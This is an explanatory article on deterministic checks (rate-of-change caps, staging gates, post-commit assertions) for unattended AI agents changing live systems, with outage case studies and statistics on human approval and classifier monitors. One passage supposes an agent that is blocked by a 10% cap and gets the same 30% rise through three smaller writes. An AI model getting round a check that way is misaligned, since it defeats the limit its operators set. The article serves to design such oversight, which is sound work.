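# Rate-of-change caps, staging gates and post-commit assertions for unattended AI agents

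## Unattended agent pipelines and where automatic checks sit in them

Rate-of-change caps, staging gates and post-commit assertions are automatic checks on changes that software makes to a running computer system. A rate-of-change cap limits how far a value may move in one change or one period, unless the change has a recorded reason. A staging gate holds a proposed change apart from the real system until the change meets given conditions. A post-commit assertion tests a condition on the real system after the change and, if the test fails, triggers an alarm, a halt or a return to the earlier state. Engineers used such checks long before AI agents existed, but the checks matter more now that agents change databases, prices and servers with nobody reading each change.

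### How an agent changes a live system

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. An agent works in a loop. A language model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then produces a request in a fixed format, such as a request to run a query or set a value to 44. An ordinary program around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request.

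The model can access other systems only through the harness, which holds the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that prove to a database or a cloud provider that a caller has authority. A database that receives a valid credential runs the command, whether an engineer wrote it carefully or a model generated it in error. If real users or real money depend on that database now, it is a live system (engineers also say "production").

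An agent pipeline is unattended if no person reviews each change before it takes effect, regardless of how capable the agent is. It is still unattended if someone wrote the instructions or reads the log the next morning. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a common design in which the agent sleeps most of the time, wakes on a timer or an outside event, does one run of work "without direct supervision", saves some notes and goes back to sleep. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* puts a similar arrangement at the top of a scale of orchestration, where software turns a schedule or a queue into continuous work and people step in only when something fails. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents all day while people still decide whether to deploy a system, so the deployment decision is attended even if nobody has read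 much of the code.

The example from here on is an imaginary online shop that sells 5,000 items. At 2 a.m. each day, an agent reads the previous day's traffic and sales, then sets the number of web servers and the price of every item. Nobody looks at the shop until 9 a.m.

### How long agents run and how often people approve

Most stretches of agent work are still short. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The 99.9th percentile changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 before falling somewhat. These figures come from interactive sessions, so they exclude unattended agents, such as those scheduled to run overnight.

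Total run time grows faster when someone runs several agents at once than when they run one for longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. Vaughan (2026) reports from the same study that OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile accumulate 71 hours of agent run time a day, equivalent to about three agents working round the clock. No one person can watch all of that, partly because people need sleep.

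Some widely reported figures measure a task's difficulty by the hours a person would need, and these are easy to misread as agent run times. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of users in May 2026 gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The second figure is still relevant to unattended pipelines, because the agents did not finish the other 54% on their own and an unattended pipeline has no one available to help.

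Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to read plans but approve commands without reading them.

Full automatic approval also becomes more common as users gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users use it in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them use it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, which is plausible, but that kind of oversight requires somebody to be watching.

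The same study sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are uncertain because a Claude model classified each action without seeing the rest of the session.

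Companies that run AI agents are under pressure to review less of the agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1, and that reading everything their agents write would take even non-technical staff half the work week. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting on a person. An AI laboratory is not a typical employer, but any firm where most delays have this cause has an obvious reason to let agents proceed without human review.

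### The same problem before AI

Site reliability engineering (SRE), a practice Google started, means running large computer services by writing software to operate them. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, recall that two decades ago a small team ran Google's few thousand servers per site with scripts named "Assigner", "Autoreplacer" and "Babysitter". Such a script changes a live system faster than people can follow and makes a wrong change as quickly as a right one, which is also why the shop's agent is worrying.

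The plainest case is a change to YouTube's caching configuration, which controls how the service stores frequently used data for quick access. The engineers were "pretty sure" it was harmless and deployed it everywhere at once. It disabled the service for 13 minutes. No AI was involved, and people had thought about the change beforehand.

SRE also supplies most of the vocabulary:

- The *commit* is the moment a change takes effect on the live system. (Programmers also use the word for saving a version of some files; that is a version-control commit, and it may change nothing live.)
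- The *blast radius* is how much of a system one faulty change can damage. For the YouTube change it was the whole service.
- A *canary* is a small part of the live system that receives a change first, so that harm shows there before it spreads. Walcer and colleagues think one would have curbed the YouTube outage.
- A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier known good state. They recommend having a "Big Red Button" for this, a simple action that reverts the change, and choosing it before making the change.
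- An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every permitted state of a system, or across every permitted change of state. "Every item has a price above zero" is an invariant on the shop's state. "No price moves by more than 10% in a night" is an invariant on change.

An agent is harder to test in advance than a conventional script, which usually does the same thing each night given the same input. A language model can produce different requests from nearly the same input, including requests nobody thought to test for. Operators therefore have to rely more on testing the changes and less on testing the program that makes them.

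### Where the three checks sit

Every change the shop's agent makes goes through the same stages. The agent proposes new values, the proposal waits, the commit makes it live, and the shop then runs well or badly with the new values.

A rate-of-change cap compares each proposed value with a baseline, the earlier value. Because it needs only those two numbers, it can run before anything else happens, but it checks only the size of the change, not whether the change is sensible.

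The proposal waits on a proposed-change branch, which is a separate version of the code, configuration or data. A gate can test all 5,000 prices together there, or start a server with the new configuration to see whether it runs. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because no customer is using the branch. The absence of customers also means that the branch can differ from the live shop in some way that matters.

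The post-commit assertion checks the result of a change after it goes live. It is the only one of the three checks that can examine what actually happened, including any step that went wrong between the branch and the live shop. If the change is harmful, the harm has already begun by the time the assertion runs.

### Permissions, request limits, approval and model judges

Four other controls often stand near these checks, and people confuse them with one another.

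Permissions limit what an agent may touch. The shop's agent needs permission to write prices, and the same permission that lets it set a kettle to $29.10 lets it set the kettle to $0.29. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything outside, is a stricter version of the same idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Many projects may not even have basic permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that under 1% of the agent configuration files it found in public code repositories declare any permission boundary, though it describes the parser used to get that figure as fragile.

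A request rate limit restricts how often an agent may act but, unlike a rate-of-change cap, doesn't limit how much each action changes. One permitted request can rewrite all 5,000 prices, while a thousand requests might each move one price by a cent. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the documentation for a system that runs agents on code repositories, describes several of these controls. Agents hold read-only credentials, and a separate component validates and performs every write. An administrator can set a request limit of, say, five runs an hour per user, which doesn't restrict what each run does. By default, one run may hand work to only one further agent, because the number of agents would grow exponentially if each could start three more. This handoff limit is close to a rate-of-change cap because it restricts how many objects one run may add.

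With human approval, a person reviews a change before it is committed. A reviewer can in principle catch anything, including a small change that makes no sense, but in practice their attention runs out. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers guarding their own database might do better, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the numbers to support a product decision. These caveats don't as easily account for the decline over the session. Approval can also be an ineffective check when the person is thinking hard. In the randomized trial in Anthropic's *How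 AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent, and 86% of the time they chose the option it had been randomly assigned to favor.

A second model can check each action in place of a person. In the tester study, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had stopped. Another 110 got past both. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

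Madatha argues that a non-deterministic component cannot be a trustworthy control on another one. Taken literally, that seems too strong, since a judge model that stops nearly nine in ten dangerous commands is clearly worth having. The better argument for deterministic checks is that they fail differently from a model. They always give the same result for the same input, engineers can read and test their rules, and no wording in a web page or a customer's message can change how they calculate that result. However, they cannot interpret meaning, which the judge model can do at least partly.

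### One harmless change

"Cheap" here means a few lines of deterministic code and no model call. For the shop, one line of each check might look like this:

```
# cap, on the proposal
abs(new_servers - old_servers) <= 0.25 * old_servers

# gate, on the branch
len(branch_prices) == 5000 and min(branch_prices) > 0

# assertion, on the live shop, ten minutes after the commit
healthy_servers() == new_servers
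```

Automatic checks take little work to write and run. But when a check stops a safe change (a benign block), the shop loses whatever that change was worth, however simple the check's code is.

Suppose traffic rose a little yesterday. At two o'clock the agent proposes increasing the number of servers from 40 to 44 and changing the prices of 180 of the 5,000 items. The largest price change is for a kettle, from $30.00 to $29.10.

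The caps run first. The shop allows the server count to change by up to 25% a night and any price by up to 10%. The proposal changes the server count by 10% and the kettle's price by 3%, so it passes and needs no stated reason. The harness then writes the new values to a branch, where the gate counts 5,000 prices and finds none at zero. At 2:06 the harness commits the change by copying the branch to the live shop, and from then on customers pay $29.10 for the kettle.

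At sixteen minutes past, a script counts the servers that respond and gets 44. It loads the kettle's page, which shows the new price, and compares the last ten minutes of orders with the usual number for that hour. All three checks pass, so the script writes a line to the log and stops. If only 31 servers had responded, it would have rolled back to 40 servers and the old prices. The rollback would not have cancelled orders placed in the meantime, and any refund the shop owed would have needed a separate compensating action.

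The agent might also have been wrong to cut the kettle's price. Perhaps the kettle was selling well and the price should have gone up. The 3% cut would still pass all three checks.

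## Caps on how far a value may move

A rate-of-change cap limits how far a value may move, so a script needs both the old value and the new one to check it. If a kettle is priced at $60 tonight, the script can't tell whether that breaks the cap without yesterday's price. By contrast, the script needs only tonight's prices to check the invariant that every price is above zero.

In code, the invariant checks only the new value, `ok(new)`, while the cap compares it with the old one, `ok(old, new)`, so they catch different mistakes. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and cuts the kettle's price from $30.00 to $0.29. The new price is above zero, so it passes the invariant, but a 10% cap stops the 99% drop. If the kettle has already been priced at $0.29 for a year, it passes the cap every night because the price hasn't changed.

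Some tools offer both kinds of rule. TensorFlow's *tfmd.proto.schema_pb2.DatasetConstraints*, a documentation page for Google's machine-learning library, lists four limits on the number of examples in a dataset. Two set a minimum and a maximum count for one dataset, and the other two, a "drift" comparator and a "version" comparator, limit changes in the count. Each comparator has a lowest and a highest permitted fraction, so an engineer could let the count fall to 0.8 of its earlier value but rise to 1.5 times it. Separate limits for rises and falls make sense for the shop too, because too few servers can take the site down, while too many only cost money.

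### Absolute, relative and logarithmic caps

There are three common ways to measure the move:

```
absolute:      abs(new - old) <= a
relative:      abs(new - old) <= r * abs(old)
logarithmic:   abs(log(new / old)) <= L
```

The logarithmic form limits the ratio of the new value to the old. If L is log(1.1), or about 0.095, the new value may range from the old value divided by 1.1 to the old value multiplied by 1.1. The table shows what each form permits for items at different prices.

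| Old price | Absolute cap of $3 | Relative cap of 10% | Logarithmic cap, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | up to $5.00, or down to nothing | $1.80 to $2.20 | $1.82 to $2.20 |
| $30.00 | $27.00 to $33.00 | $27.00 to $33.00 | $27.27 to $33.00 |
| $900.00 | $897.00 to $903.00 | $810.00 to $990.00 | $818.18 to $990.00 |

An absolute cap works only if the values are of similar size. The $3 cap is reasonable for the kettle, useless for a $2 teaspoon and very strict for a $900 fridge.

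A relative cap scales with the price, but it isn't symmetrical. If a $100 item rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at $99, because the fall is 10% of $110. A rise of r followed by a fall of r multiplies the price by (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r². At 10%, each pair of moves lowers the price by 1%, and thirty pairs leave it at about 74% of its starting value.

This asymmetry can interfere with a rollback. After a 10% cut, restoring the old price requires an 11.1% rise, which a 10% cap blocks. If the shop's assertion fails at 2:16 a.m. and the rollback goes through the same cap as any other write, the items with the deepest cuts keep their reduced prices. A logarithmic cap avoids the problem because it allows the reverse of any move it allows. Otherwise, the shop has to exempt rollbacks from the cap.

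Relative and logarithmic caps give nearly the same result when limits are tight ($27.00 and $27.27 for the kettle), but they diverge as limits loosen. A relative cap of 100% lets a price double or fall to zero, whereas a logarithmic cap with a factor of 2 lets it at most double or halve.

Whole numbers cause a different problem. The shop's 25% cap lets 40 servers become anything from 30 to 50. If the shop had only three servers, the permitted range would be 2.25 to 3.75, and the only whole number in it is three, so the count could never change. The usual fix is to permit whichever is larger, one server or 25%:

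```
abs(new_servers - old_servers) <= max(1, 0.25 * old_servers)
```

### Zero and missing values

Suppose the shop gave an item away last week, so its old price is $0.00. Ten percent of zero is zero, so a relative cap written as above will never let that price change. A version that divides by the old price fails with an error instead, and so does the logarithmic form.

A relative cap handles a new value of zero more easily, because the fall is 100% and any limit below that stops it. But if the cap compares logarithms, Python raises an error, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the harness logs the error and carries on, the zero price goes live.

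Missing values are harder, because the same rule can pass or fail depending on how someone wrote it. Many programs represent a failed numerical reading as NaN, short for "not a number", and every ordinary size comparison with NaN comes out false. These two lines look equivalent:

```
if abs(new - old) > 3: block()
if not abs(new - old) <= 3: block()
```

If the price is missing, both comparisons are false. The first line therefore lets the change through, while the `not` in the second line blocks it. SQL has a similar trap, because a comparison with a missing value gives "unknown". A CHECK constraint, which tests rows as they enter a table, accepts "unknown", but a WHERE clause does not select those rows.

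It is safer to handle these cases before doing any arithmetic:

```
def price_cap(old, new, factor=1.10):
    if old is None or new is None:
        return "hold"
    if old <= 0 or new <= 0:
        return "hold"
    if old / factor <= new <= old * factor:
        return "pass"
    return "hold"
```

The last test checks whether the price is inside the range, so a NaN fails it and results in "hold". New items are also held because they have no old price. A cap can't check a first price, so the shop needs an invariant on state for that, such as requiring the price to be between one and three times what the supplier charges.

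### How small steps add up

A cap of 10% a night limits each change but not the total. If the agent raises the price of the $30 kettle by 10% every night, every change is within the cap, but after 30 nights the kettle costs $523.48, about 17.4 (1.1^30) times its starting price. Thirty nightly cuts of 10% would bring the price down to $1.27.

An agent can do this without a dramatic malfunction. It might read that yesterday's sales were strong, raise the price a little, and get the same reading the next night because of an error in the sales figures.

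Drift can also happen within one night if the cap applies to each change instead of each period. Suppose the agent requests a 30% rise and gets an error citing a 10% limit. It may well try three 10% rises instead, since retrying in a different form is a sensible response to most errors. Each rise passes, and the total is 33.1%. So a nightly cap should compare each new price with the price at a fixed time, such as midnight, however many writes the agent has made since.

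The standard remedy for slower drift is a second cap with an older baseline. Suppose the shop keeps the 10% nightly cap and adds a rule that no price may be more than 25% above or below its value a week ago. The agent can still raise the kettle to $33.00 and then $36.30. On the third night a further 10% would make it $39.93, which is more than 25% above $30.00, so the weekly cap stops it at $37.50. The price then has to wait until the baseline, which is also moving, catches up. This table gives the highest price the kettle can reach:

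| Night | Nightly cap only | Nightly and weekly caps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $39.93 | $37.50 |
| 7 | $58.46 | $37.50 |
| 14 | $113.92 | $46.88 |
| 21 | $222.01 | $58.59 |
| 30 | $523.48 | $88.62 |

The weekly cap reduces a 17-fold rise to a threefold one. It also gives people more time to notice the rise, because the kettle is only at $37.50 after a week. But 25% a week still compounds, and over 52 weeks it permits a rise of more than 100,000-fold. Any cap whose baseline moves with the value has this weakness. To limit the total change, the shop needs a baseline that the agent can't move, such as a list price set by a person. If every price must stay between half and twice its list price, the kettle stays between $15 and $60 until someone changes the list price.

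Neither cap catches a price that moves back and forth. The kettle's price could alternate between $30 and $33 every night for a year, annoying customers, and still pass both. To prevent this, the shop can add up the sizes of the week's moves, ignoring direction, and cap the total.

Budgets of this kind already exist for money. Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, offers spend limits in AI Gateway, its service for managing requests to AI models. These limits cap the total dollars spent across all requests and work separately from ordinary request limits. Customers can choose a rolling window or a fixed one that resets at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. With a fixed daily limit of $100, an agent could spend $100 at 11:55 p.m. and another $100 at 12:05 a.m. A rolling 24-hour window would block the second $100 because it would still count the first.

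Designers also have to decide what happens to a change that exceeds the cap. The harness can reject the change and keep the old value, or clamp it, which means moving the value as far as the cap allows. Clamping works well when the agent is right about the direction, as when traffic has doubled and the shop needs more servers, but badly when the agent repeats an error. If the agent proposes $0.29 for the kettle every night and the harness clamps each proposal to a 10% cut, the kettle costs $14.35 after a week. Rejecting the proposals would have kept the price at $30.00 and put seven identical alarms in the log.

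### Capping how many objects change

The caps described so far apply to one value at a time. If the agent misreads a currency and cuts all 5,000 prices by 9%, each cut is within the 10% limit, so the cap blocks none of them.

A count cap restricts how many objects one change or one period may affect:

```
changed = sum(new[i] != old[i] for i in items)
changed <= 0.10 * len(items)
```

A 10% count cap would have allowed the 180 price changes (3.6% of all prices) that the agent made on the harmless night in the earlier example, and it would have stopped the currency error at 500 items. By itself, it wouldn't have stopped the $0.29 kettle, because that was only one change. The shop needs a value cap to catch large errors in a few items and a count cap to catch small errors in many.

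Deletions need a count cap most of all. A deleted object has no new value, so there is no distance to measure, and deleting one object is usually routine.

### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

An outage at Cloudflare shows this, although the cause was a conventional cleanup task rather than an AI agent. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes. Cloudflare advertises these prefixes to other networks so that traffic can reach the customer. If Cloudflare withdraws a prefix, connections to those addresses time out.

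Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, which staff had been doing by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the company wrote a task to automate this. At regular intervals, the task would request the list of prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them. The request ended in `?pending_delete`, with no value after the name, but the server looked up prefixes awaiting deletion only if `pending_delete` had a non-empty value. The server therefore returned every prefix, and the task started deleting all 4,306.

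The programmer had included a restriction in the query, but in a form the server didn't recognize. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) thinks the server expected `pending_delete=true`. Hochstein first assumed that somebody had forgotten the restriction, a mistake familiar from several earlier jobs. A reviewer who looked only for a missing restriction could easily have passed the code.

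The task began at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers got involved at 18:13, after failures on one of the company's own websites, and one of them shut the task down at 18:46. In those 50 minutes it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total. Repairs were slow because the task had also deleted settings attached to some of the prefixes. Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:20, but roughly 300 needed manual work and the last came back at 23:03. (Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, which is an hour longer than its own timeline implies.)

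A value cap would not have triggered, because each deletion looked like the ones customers request. An ordinary invariant would have helped little more, since having 4,305 prefixes is as acceptable as having 4,306. An engineer could have set a floor of, say, 4,000 prefixes, but that would have allowed 306 deletions first.

The effect of a count cap is easy to estimate. The following is a calculation from Cloudflare's figures and does not come from Cloudflare:

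```
average rate:       1,100 prefixes / 50 minutes = 22 per minute
cap of 1%:          0.01 * 4,306 = 43 prefixes
time to reach cap:  43 / 22 = just under 2 minutes
```

On these assumptions, the task would have stopped at about 17:58, a quarter of an hour before the engineers got involved. It would have withdrawn 43 prefixes instead of 1,100, about 4% as many. The two minutes is approximate because the deletions probably didn't run at a steady rate, but the 43 doesn't depend on the rate.

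A cap on the number of planned deletions could have worked even better. The server returned the whole list before the task deleted anything, so the task could have compared the list's length with the limit and stopped before withdrawing any prefixes. Counting deletions as they happen is still a useful backup, because a program may delete more than its plan lists.

The cap also has to apply across runs. Cloudflare's task ran regularly, so a limit of 43 per run would have allowed another 43 each time. Either the count has to cover a longer period, such as a day, or the task has to stay off after reaching the cap until a person turns it back on.

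It is harder to say whether 1% is a sensible limit. Choosing a limit requires a history of how many prefixes Cloudflare removes on a normal day, which Cloudflare has not published. Still, it would be surprising if any reasonable limit allowed 4,306 deletions at once.

It also helped that the task deleted the prefixes one at a time, and at its average rate would have needed over three hours to delete them all. A request rate limit of one deletion a minute would have stretched that to three days, and somebody would very probably have noticed within the first day. But a rate limit alone only slows the harm, and a person still has to stop it.

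Cloudflare came to a similar view. Tuber and Trumic announced that the company would improve its monitoring to detect changes that happen "too fast or too broadly", such as rapid withdrawals of prefixes, and disable further deployment when it detects one. They call this a circuit breaker, after the electrical switch that cuts off excessive current and stays off until someone resets it. They also hoped to trip it with signals from customers' own services, which would make it partly a post-commit assertion.

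There is no public sign so far that Cloudflare has built the breaker for withdrawals, though it may have done so without announcing it. In May 2026 the company published *Code Orange*, an account of a long reliability program it had just completed. The post covers gradual rollout of configuration and better handling of bad files, but doesn't mention a breaker for withdrawals. In it, Cloudflare says it has finished the work that would have prevented two global outages in late 2025. The post was still the newest entry on Cloudflare's list of outage reports when the list was last saved, in August 2026.

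The cleanup task was part of this reliability program. As Hochstein points out, Cloudflare was automating a risky manual job to make it safer. Firms hand work to unattended agents for much the same reason. But a person doing the cleanup by hand would probably have wondered why the list had 4,306 entries.

Google had a similar accident years earlier, which Coding Blocks, a programming podcast, retells from Google's book on site reliability engineering. Engineers re-ran a process for erasing disks on a content delivery network, a set of servers that hold copies of data close to users. No machines were left to erase, but the software took the empty list to mean every machine and wiped almost all of them. The team then added sanity checks and some rate limiting. In the chapter covering this history, Google admits that automation has been "actively harmful on a number of occasions", but maintains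 that systems of its size need it.

In both accidents, a program took an empty value to mean "everything". This mistake recurs because many programs treat an empty filter as no filter. Cloudflare plans to standardize its interface so that programs can check whether a request is properly formed, which should prevent this particular bug. A count cap is cruder, but it would stop the deletions whatever their cause, including an agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

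### Capping the size of an input

Caps can protect a system from its inputs as well as from a program's actions. In the best-documented recent case, also from Cloudflare, many websites that depend on the company returned errors on 18 November 2025 because an automatically generated file had grown too large.

The file belonged to Bot Management, a product that uses a machine-learning model to tell human visitors from automated ones. The file lists the features, or input measurements, that the model uses. According to Cloudflare (2025), software regenerated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to the machines across its network. Nobody looked at the versions, just as nobody looks at the shop's prices before 9 a.m.

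The growth began with a change to database permissions. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) explains that the query used to generate the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. Before the change, the query could reach only one database. Afterwards it could also reach a second one with the same table, so it returned each feature twice.

Cloudflare already had a limit on the size of this file, and the outage happened because the file exceeded it. The program that handles web traffic set aside memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, and crashed when a file contained more than 200. Willison (2025) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as saying that the software's limit "was below its doubled size". The published numbers don't quite fit together, since twice 60 is only 120. Either the file had more than tripled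 in size or "doubled" refers to something other than the number of features in use.

The limit of 200 was a loose invariant on a single state, whereas a cap on growth would have compared the new file with an earlier one. A 20% cap would have fired at 73 features, and a file of twice the usual size would have far exceeded it whichever reading of the numbers is right. The program that generates the file could have run this test once, before any other machine received a copy.

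How a system responds to a failed test matters as much as the threshold. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to keep the system in its previous state and raise an alert when an input is implausible. Google has found it generally safer to keep running on the old configuration until a person approves the new one. Cloudflare would then have used a list of features a few minutes out of date, which would hardly have mattered. One of Google's examples is an alert if a configuration is "N% smaller than the previous version", because a sudden drop in size often means that some data is missing. Cloudflare's file grew, so a cap on size changes needs an upper limit as well.

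Cloudflare has since adopted part of this approach. It says its system now refuses a new file it can't read and keeps using the old one. That would have prevented the crash, but a readable file can still be wrong. For example, a file that lists each of 60 features twice has 120 entries, which is within the limit of 200. Only a cap on how much the file may grow or a check for duplicates would stop it.

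The choice of baseline matters more when a file is regenerated often. If a file is regenerated every five minutes, a cap of 10% per version lets it more than triple in size in an hour (1.1^12 is about 3.1). The cap should therefore also compare each new version with an older baseline, such as yesterday's version.

A cap that measures change from a bad baseline can block the repair. Suppose someone overrides the cap and a doubled file goes live. If the cap compares each version with the one before, the next doubled file passes because its size hasn't changed. When an engineer fixes the query, the correct file is half the size of the previous one, so the cap blocks it. To prevent this, the program should compare each file with the last version known to have worked, rather than the last version it sent out.

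### Errors that no cap can catch

A wrong value inside the permitted range passes every cap, like the 3% cut to a kettle that should have gone up in price. If the shop makes $3 on each $30 kettle, a 10% cut passes the cap and removes the entire profit. Under a 10% count cap, the agent could do the same to 500 items in one night. Tighter caps reduce the damage but also block more of the changes the shop wants, unless each of those has a stated reason.

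Caps also don't help when a value should have moved and did not. Suppose the supplier raises the cost of the kettle from $27 to $35 and the agent leaves the price at $30. The shop loses $5 on every sale, but the price change is zero, which passes any cap. The result would be the same if the agent had crashed and proposed nothing.

Catching this takes a rule that sets a minimum on change instead of a maximum. Google recommends alerting on late data well before the existing data is due to expire. The shop could likewise raise an alarm if the agent has written no prices by 3 a.m., which would catch the crash. It wouldn't catch the kettle's unchanged price if the agent had updated 180 other prices that night. Requiring every price to move regularly wouldn't make sense either, because the right price for a kettle may stay the same for months.

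## Choosing where to set a cap

The shop's 10% limit on price changes has so far been a guess. No limit can block every wrong change and allow every correct one, because some correct changes are large and some wrong ones are small.

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong price that goes live costs the shop $500 on average, while holding a correct price until morning costs $5, including the time someone spends looking at it. If a change has probability p of being wrong, holding it saves money on average when 500p is more than 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 1%. On these figures, a cap breaks even if it blocks 100 correct changes for every wrong one.

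### Five false alarms a night

An obvious way to choose a limit is to take it from past changes. The shop could use the 99.9th percentile, the size that only one past change in a thousand exceeded. That sounds strict, but the agent sets 5,000 prices a night:

```
expected alarms on a normal night:    5,000 * 0.001 = 5
chance of a night with no alarms:     0.999^5000 = 0.7%
```

The second figure assumes that prices move independently, in which case the shop would have two or three quiet nights a year. Real prices often move together, for example when a supplier raises its whole list, so the shop might see several quiet nights and then forty alarms at once, with the average still at five.

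The limit also depends on which changes count as history. On the harmless night described earlier, the agent changed 180 prices and left 4,820 alone. If the history includes the unchanged prices as zeros, the shop gets five alarms a night, equal to nearly 3% of the prices that moved. If it includes only the prices that moved, the limit is much higher and the shop gets 0.18 alarms a night, or one every five or six nights.

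Two standard measures of how well a cap works are recall, the share of faults that trigger an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that point to a fault. Suppose the agent gets one price badly wrong every ten nights and the cap catches 90% of these errors. Over ten nights the shop gets 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so recall is 90% but precision is under 2%.

This cap produces about 56 benign blocks per fault caught, and by the cost figures above it is still worth having. But people stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. In *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) describe the automatic checks that Meta runs while it releases changes. They consider false alarms the main drawback of these checks, and think a check that often fires for no reason is worse than none, because its owner learns to ignore it.

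### Reducing alarms by changing the test

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the limit. At the 99.999th percentile, the shop would get one false alarm every 20 nights, but more wrong prices would go live. The shop can also change what it tests.

If the shop sorts its items into 50 groups of 100 and tests each group's average price change against the 99.9th percentile for such averages, it runs 50 tests instead of 5,000 and expects 0.05 false alarms a night. Testing one total, such as the summed size of all the night's price changes, reduces this to 0.001, or one false alarm in nearly three years. Both tests would catch the currency error that cut every price by 9%, but probably not the $0.29 kettle, because a 99% cut to one item moves its group's average by only about 1%.

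The shop could also require two signals, holding a price only if the change is unusually large and a second test, such as a comparison with the supplier's cost, also flags it. If the second test flags 5% of normal changes and the signals are independent, false alarms fall from five a night to 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. But a clearance sale cuts prices a lot while costs stay the same, so it would trip both tests, and the number could stay near five. Requiring both signals also lowers recall. If each independently catches 90% of faults, only 81% will trigger both.

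| Test | False alarms on a normal night | Kettle at $0.29 | Every price cut by 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each price, 99.9th percentile | 5 | caught | missed if the limit is 10% |
| Each price, 99.999th percentile | 0.05 | caught | missed |
| Each price, plus a second signal | 0.25 | caught if both fire | missed if the limit is 10% |
| 50 group averages | 0.05 | missed | caught |
| One total | 0.001 | missed | caught |

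Combining a very loose limit on each price with limits on the group averages and the total works better than any single row. Together, they would catch both faults and raise about one false alarm every ten nights. A 20% error in a single price could still get through.

In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues tested column grouping on data for two recommendation systems, each with at least 20,000 input columns. Many columns rise and fall together, so one harmless event can set off hundreds of alarms. Their method clusters the correlated columns and checks each cluster for unusual averages. At the threshold that caught 90% of failures, it had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other.

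These ratios come from small samples. Each dataset covered about a month, and only about five days in the first counted as failures under the strictest definition. In the second, between 44% and 59% of days counted as failures, so an alarm every day would have been right about half the time.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

The shop could also set a target for precision directly. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain a method that starts by ranking each new value against n past values known to be normal:

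```
p = (number of past values at least as extreme + 1) / (n + 1)
```

A small p-value means that the new value is unusual. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the night's 5,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k / 5,000) × α, and flags the first k. Here α is the share of alarms that the shop will allow to be false, on average. In a demonstration on a public dataset of space shuttle readings, with α at 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the method caught 99% of the anomalies.

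The method needs a long history of past changes. With 1,000 of them, p can't be smaller than 1/1,001, and at α = 20% the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 25 prices look that extreme. It could catch a corrupted supplier file, but not a single kettle at $0.29. Flagging a single price takes about 25,000 past changes. The shop can collect that many in five nights by pooling all its items, but then it judges teaspoons and fridges by the same standard. Collecting a separate history that long for each item would take 68 years.

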